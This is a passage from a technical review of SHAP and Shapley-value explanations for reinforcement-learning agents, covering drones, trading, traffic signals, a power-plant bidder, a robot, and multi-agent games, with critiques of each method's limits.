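With an R² of 0.618, the mean squared error is 38.2% of the variance of the weights, so the typical error is the square root of that, about 0.62 standard deviations. This doesn't mean that each SHAP value is off by 38%. A variable that ranks low in the tree model could account for much of the missing variation, and the error may be concentrated in rare situations such as near-collisions.

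One possible reason for the poor fit is that, in the formula for the weights, a neighbour's weight depends on the scores of the other five. If all six scores are equal, each neighbour gets 1/6, or about 0.17. If the other five scores are lower by 2, the same neighbour gets 0.60, although nothing about it has changed. A tree model given variables for only one neighbour at a time can't predict this difference, however much data it has.

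The order of the top variables is also less certain than it looks. A neighbour's rank depends on how its distance compares with the other neighbours' distances, so the trees can often use either rank or distance. The combined importance of the two is therefore better supported than the claim that one matters more than the other.

Plots of the recorded weights show that in sparse swarms the first three neighbours got most of the attention, while near the desired density all six got about 1/6 each. Attention rose for neighbours that were turning towards the drone or were on a collision course with it. It also rose for neighbours about to hit an obstacle, even when the drone itself was safe.

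Even a perfect tree model would explain only the attention weights, not the drone's action. The policy also receives the neighbours' states by a route that bypasses the weights, so a neighbour with a weight of zero can still affect the action. The policy chooses the most probable action from a list that includes fixed accelerations, so a small change in attention may not alter the choice. Zhou and colleagues say only targeted interventions can show whether these attention patterns improve performance. A simple intervention would be to set every weight to 1/6 during flight and count collisions. This would be most informative in sparse swarms, where the learned weights are far from equal.

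SHAP could explain the drone's action probabilities directly, without the tree model, much as Qian and colleagues explained the policies of game-playing agents.

Coletta and colleagues had no choice but to use a stand-in. Stock exchanges publish orders without the traders' names, so the traders' policies are unknown and nobody can even tell which orders came from the same trader. K-SHAP works in three steps:

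1. Train one model, a random forest, to predict the order from the state of the market, using all traders' orders together.
2. Compute the SHAP values of this model for every recorded market state.
3. Sort the resulting lists of SHAP values into clusters with *k*-means, and treat each cluster as one strategy.

Coletta and colleagues tested this in simulated markets, where they knew each trader's strategy. They measured how well the clusters matched those strategies using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for one no better than chance. The table compares K-SHAP with the best other method they tried.

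| Number of strategies | K-SHAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

K-SHAP was clearly the best method, but with six strategies it was not much better than chance. In two other markets, each with one short-sighted and one far-sighted trader, it failed almost completely, with scores of 0.00 and 0.02. The scores rose to 0.42 and 0.25 when Coletta and colleagues first compressed the SHAP values to two dimensions.

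They also split real orders for each of three NASDAQ stocks into three clusters. Separate networks for the clusters predicted the orders with 19% to 36% less squared error than a single network. This suggests that the clusters capture real differences in behaviour, though it doesn't show that each cluster is a strategy.

K-SHAP can separate trading strategies only if the traders act in different market states, because its SHAP values depend only on the state and not on the order a trader placed. If one trader buys 100 shares and another sells 100 in exactly the same state, the model predicts the average of the two orders. Both orders then get identical SHAP values and end up in the same cluster.

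This also casts doubt on K-SHAP's perfect result on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or betray each other. Coletta and colleagues used one strategy that always cooperated and one that always betrayed, and included the opponent's previous move in the state. K-SHAP separated the two strategies without error. But if the two play each other, then after the first round the cooperator always sees a betrayal and the betrayer always sees cooperation, so the state alone is enough to identify the player. When Coletta and colleagues removed the state, the clusters were random.

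K-SHAP would give misleading results for a flock with a shared policy, because all the prey follow the same strategy. *k*-means would still return as many clusters as the analyst asked for, but the clusters would correspond to different situations, such as fleeing a predator or swimming in open water, rather than different strategies.

### Which network the traffic-signal values explain

Zhang and colleagues used the MADDPG algorithm to train four traffic lights in a two-by-two grid of intersections. Every ten seconds, each light chooses whether north–south or west–east traffic gets green. MADDPG can handle continuous actions, but the actions here are binary.

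Each agent has two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes only local traffic as input and outputs the probability of each action. The critic estimates future reward from the traffic at all four intersections and the other agents' action probabilities. After training, only the actor controls the light.

Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to each agent's neural networks. The tool MARLens displays the SHAP values as bars, coloured by the agent each feature comes from. One of the traffic experts who tried the tool noticed that features from other intersections had high bars, and concluded that the agents observe each other's actions and cooperate.

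That conclusion holds only if the bars describe the actor, but they probably describe the critic. An actor that sees only local traffic can't respond directly to another light's action, though a queue on a connecting road may give it some information about that action. If the bars describe the critic, they show only that the estimated reward depends on traffic elsewhere, which could be true even if the lights don't coordinate.

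The same ambiguity appears in the 17th training episode, when two of the lights kept west–east green throughout while north–south traffic piled up. SHAP ranked the north–south approach highest for one of these lights. The expert explained that the congestion there had greatly reduced the reward. This makes sense as an explanation of the critic's estimate, but it doesn't explain the light's action, which hardly changed during the episode.

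The missing background set also matters here because traffic came in four stages, the first with only west–east traffic and the second with only north–south traffic. Almost any north–south queue is unusual compared with a background set from the first stage and could get a large SHAP value, but the same queue is normal compared with a background set from the second.

Some of the most useful discoveries in MARLens came from methods other than SHAP. In a test episode, an expert found vehicles stuck at one intersection. Decision trees that imitated the agent's networks suggested that the agent ignored the road where the vehicles were waiting, so the expert recommended adding waiting time to the reward. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the tool by asking six experts and ten traffic-engineering students about its workflow, design and usability. Participants evidently found it helpful, but nobody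 checked a queue's SHAP value by hiding that queue from a trained traffic-signal agent.

### Bids and laser readings explained directly

The power plant in the ASSUME tutorial is closer to the prey, because its policy outputs two real numbers and KernelSHAP explains them directly. One is the price for the plant's minimum output, and the other is the price for any additional output. The market has twenty plants, but only this one learns, so the other nineteen don't adapt to it.

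The tutorial splits the logged observations at random, uses 85% as the background set and computes SHAP values for the rest. It justifies the split on the grounds that KernelSHAP fits a linear regression, but that regression is over coalitions of features, so it doesn't need a training set of observations.

The background set is less varied than its size suggests. The 15 training episodes all simulate the same 24 hours, so they give at most 360 observations, of which about 300 go into the background set. The same forecasts recur in every episode, so a random split puts near-copies of each explained observation in the background set. The log also includes three episodes in which the plant bid at random.

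After training, all SHAP values were very small, which ASSUME attributes to the short training. Another possible reason is that the bids hardly vary. During the first nine hours of the day, the plant raised the market price from its previous level of below €50 per megawatt-hour to almost €100, the highest bid it could make. A plant that always bids close to the maximum has SHAP values close to zero. The mean and standard deviation of the bids would show which explanation is right.

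The network's outputs are also scaled so that 1 stands for €100 per megawatt-hour, which means a seemingly negligible SHAP value of 0.01 represents €1 per megawatt-hour. The tutorial uses version 0.50.0 of the SHAP library, whose default limit of ten features sets at least 28 of the 38 values for each bid to zero.

The forecast of the price seven hours ahead ranked first for both bids. A higher forecast raised the bid for the minimum output and lowered the bid for the additional output. With longer training, the forecast for the next hour became important for both. The tutorial includes an economic explanation for these opposite effects, described there as speculation. An analyst could test it by holding the price forecast constant and measuring the plant's profit.

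The TurtleBot3 acts alone, but its observation is egocentric, like a prey agent's. It receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 180 directions, and the distance and angle to its goal. Its view is also partial, because columns can hide other columns and parts of the walls. It learned a stochastic policy, and Remman and Lekkas explained the policy's mean action, as Beechey and colleagues recommend.

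One study of a laser-equipped robot used DeepSHAP, which produced 14.5 explanations per second, compared with 0.44 for KernelSHAP. DeepSHAP is fast enough to colour each laser reading by its SHAP value while the robot drives.

Some of the results were easy to understand. When the robot drove between two columns, readings from the left column steered it right and those from the right column steered it left. When its goal was behind it, a column straight ahead reduced its forward speed.

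The wall readings were harder to interpret. They often had large SHAP values with no visible pattern, especially at the first time step of each episode, and the values could change drastically from one step to the next. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the policy has memorised the map, since the robot trained on only one. They argue that if the policy were simply avoiding obstacles, the closest ones should have the largest values.

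Memorisation is plausible, but the SHAP values alone can't establish it. SHAP relies on scans that mix readings from different places, and such a scan can contain a jagged wall that doesn't exist. The network's first layer combines 20 neighbouring readings, so it could react strongly to these artificial edges even if the policy had learned to avoid obstacles in general. Running the robot on a map with the columns moved would be a much better test. If the robot crashed more often, the policy had probably memorised the original map.

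To make the display easier to read, Remman and Lekkas grouped nearby readings and coloured each group by its average SHAP value. An average can understate a large object's importance. Suppose a wall covers 60 readings with a value of 0.01 each, and a column covers 10 readings with a value of 0.03 each. The column's average is three times the wall's, but the wall's total is 0.6 and the column's is 0.3. Positive and negative values within a group also cancel out, which makes the walls look less important than they are.

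Plotting SHAP values against feature values avoids this averaging. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses such plots to check whether an industrial compressed-air controller responds to its inputs in a physically plausible way. For the TurtleBot3, one could plot the SHAP value of each distance reading against the distance itself. A policy that avoids obstacles should have its largest SHAP values at short distances.

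### When the players are agents

Shapley values can also divide a team's success among its members. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) write in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that SHAP or equivalent methods can compute these contributions. They are therefore easy to confuse with SHAP values for features. The formula is the same, but the players are agents rather than features, and the payoff is the team's success rather than an action.

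Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, use the team's total reward as the payoff. They draw a random group of agents, run one episode with agent $i$ in the group and one without it, and average the difference over $M$ such pairs:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r^{m}_{+i} - r^{m}_{-i}\bigr)$$

Just as a hidden feature needs a substitute value, a missing agent needs a substitute action. Heuillet and colleagues tried three: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen agent in the group. In Harvest, a game in which agents must collect apples without exhausting the trees, the values from doing nothing and from copying differed by 73 points on average, compared with about 450 points earned by the whole team. They prefer doing nothing because agents that move at random can destroy trees, which distorts the results.

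In a test game with one prey and three predators of different speeds, the fastest predator caught the prey most often and had the highest Shapley value, and the slowest had the lowest. When the predators had equal speeds, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by only 5% on average. But the method is slow. With 1,000 pairs for each of five agents in Harvest, it took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

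Selmonaj and colleagues proposed a payoff that doesn't require a reward at all. Their Intended Cooperation Values measure how an agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do. One of their payoffs is a teammate's certainty, which is highest when the policy puts all its probability on one action:

$$\text{certainty} = \log|\mathcal{A}| - H(A)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the teammate's policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The method carries out the agents' chosen actions one at a time, in different orders. After each action, it measures the change in certainty of the agents that have not yet acted.

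In one example, two players must reach a target, and a locked door blocks the second player's shorter path. The first player opens the door by stepping on a key. Suppose that with the door locked, the second player would go down with probability 0.6 and left, toward the door, with probability 0.4, and that opening the door changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. The second player's certainty then rises by about 0.5 bits, and the first player gets credit for the increase.

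An agent can become more certain about what to do while its expected reward falls. Approaching predators had this effect on the prey in a game of tag. The measure of certainty also requires probabilities over a finite list of actions, so it can't be applied directly to a prey with a deterministic turning rate.

Shapley values for agents and for features measure different things, as one agent in Harvest shows. Heuillet and colleagues trained six agents in this game. Agent 5 wandered around without collecting apples, and its Shapley value was close to zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450, which confirmed that it contributed nothing.

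The SHAP values for the features of Agent 5's observation could still be large. Suppose the agent turns left with an average probability of 0.2, but 0.9 at the edge of the map. The SHAP values for turning left there must add up to 0.7, and the features that show the edge may account for most of that. These values correctly explain why the agent turns, even though the turn is useless to the team. Conversely, an agent that always chooses the same action has SHAP values of zero for all its features, even if the team depends on it.

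Heuillet and colleagues point out that their values for agents are averages over many episodes and can't explain a single action. These values would also reveal little about individuals in a flock with a shared policy. If the prey start at random positions, they are interchangeable, so by symmetry each of 50 prey gets one fiftieth of the total. The prey differ in what they observe at a given moment, and only the values for features can describe those differences.
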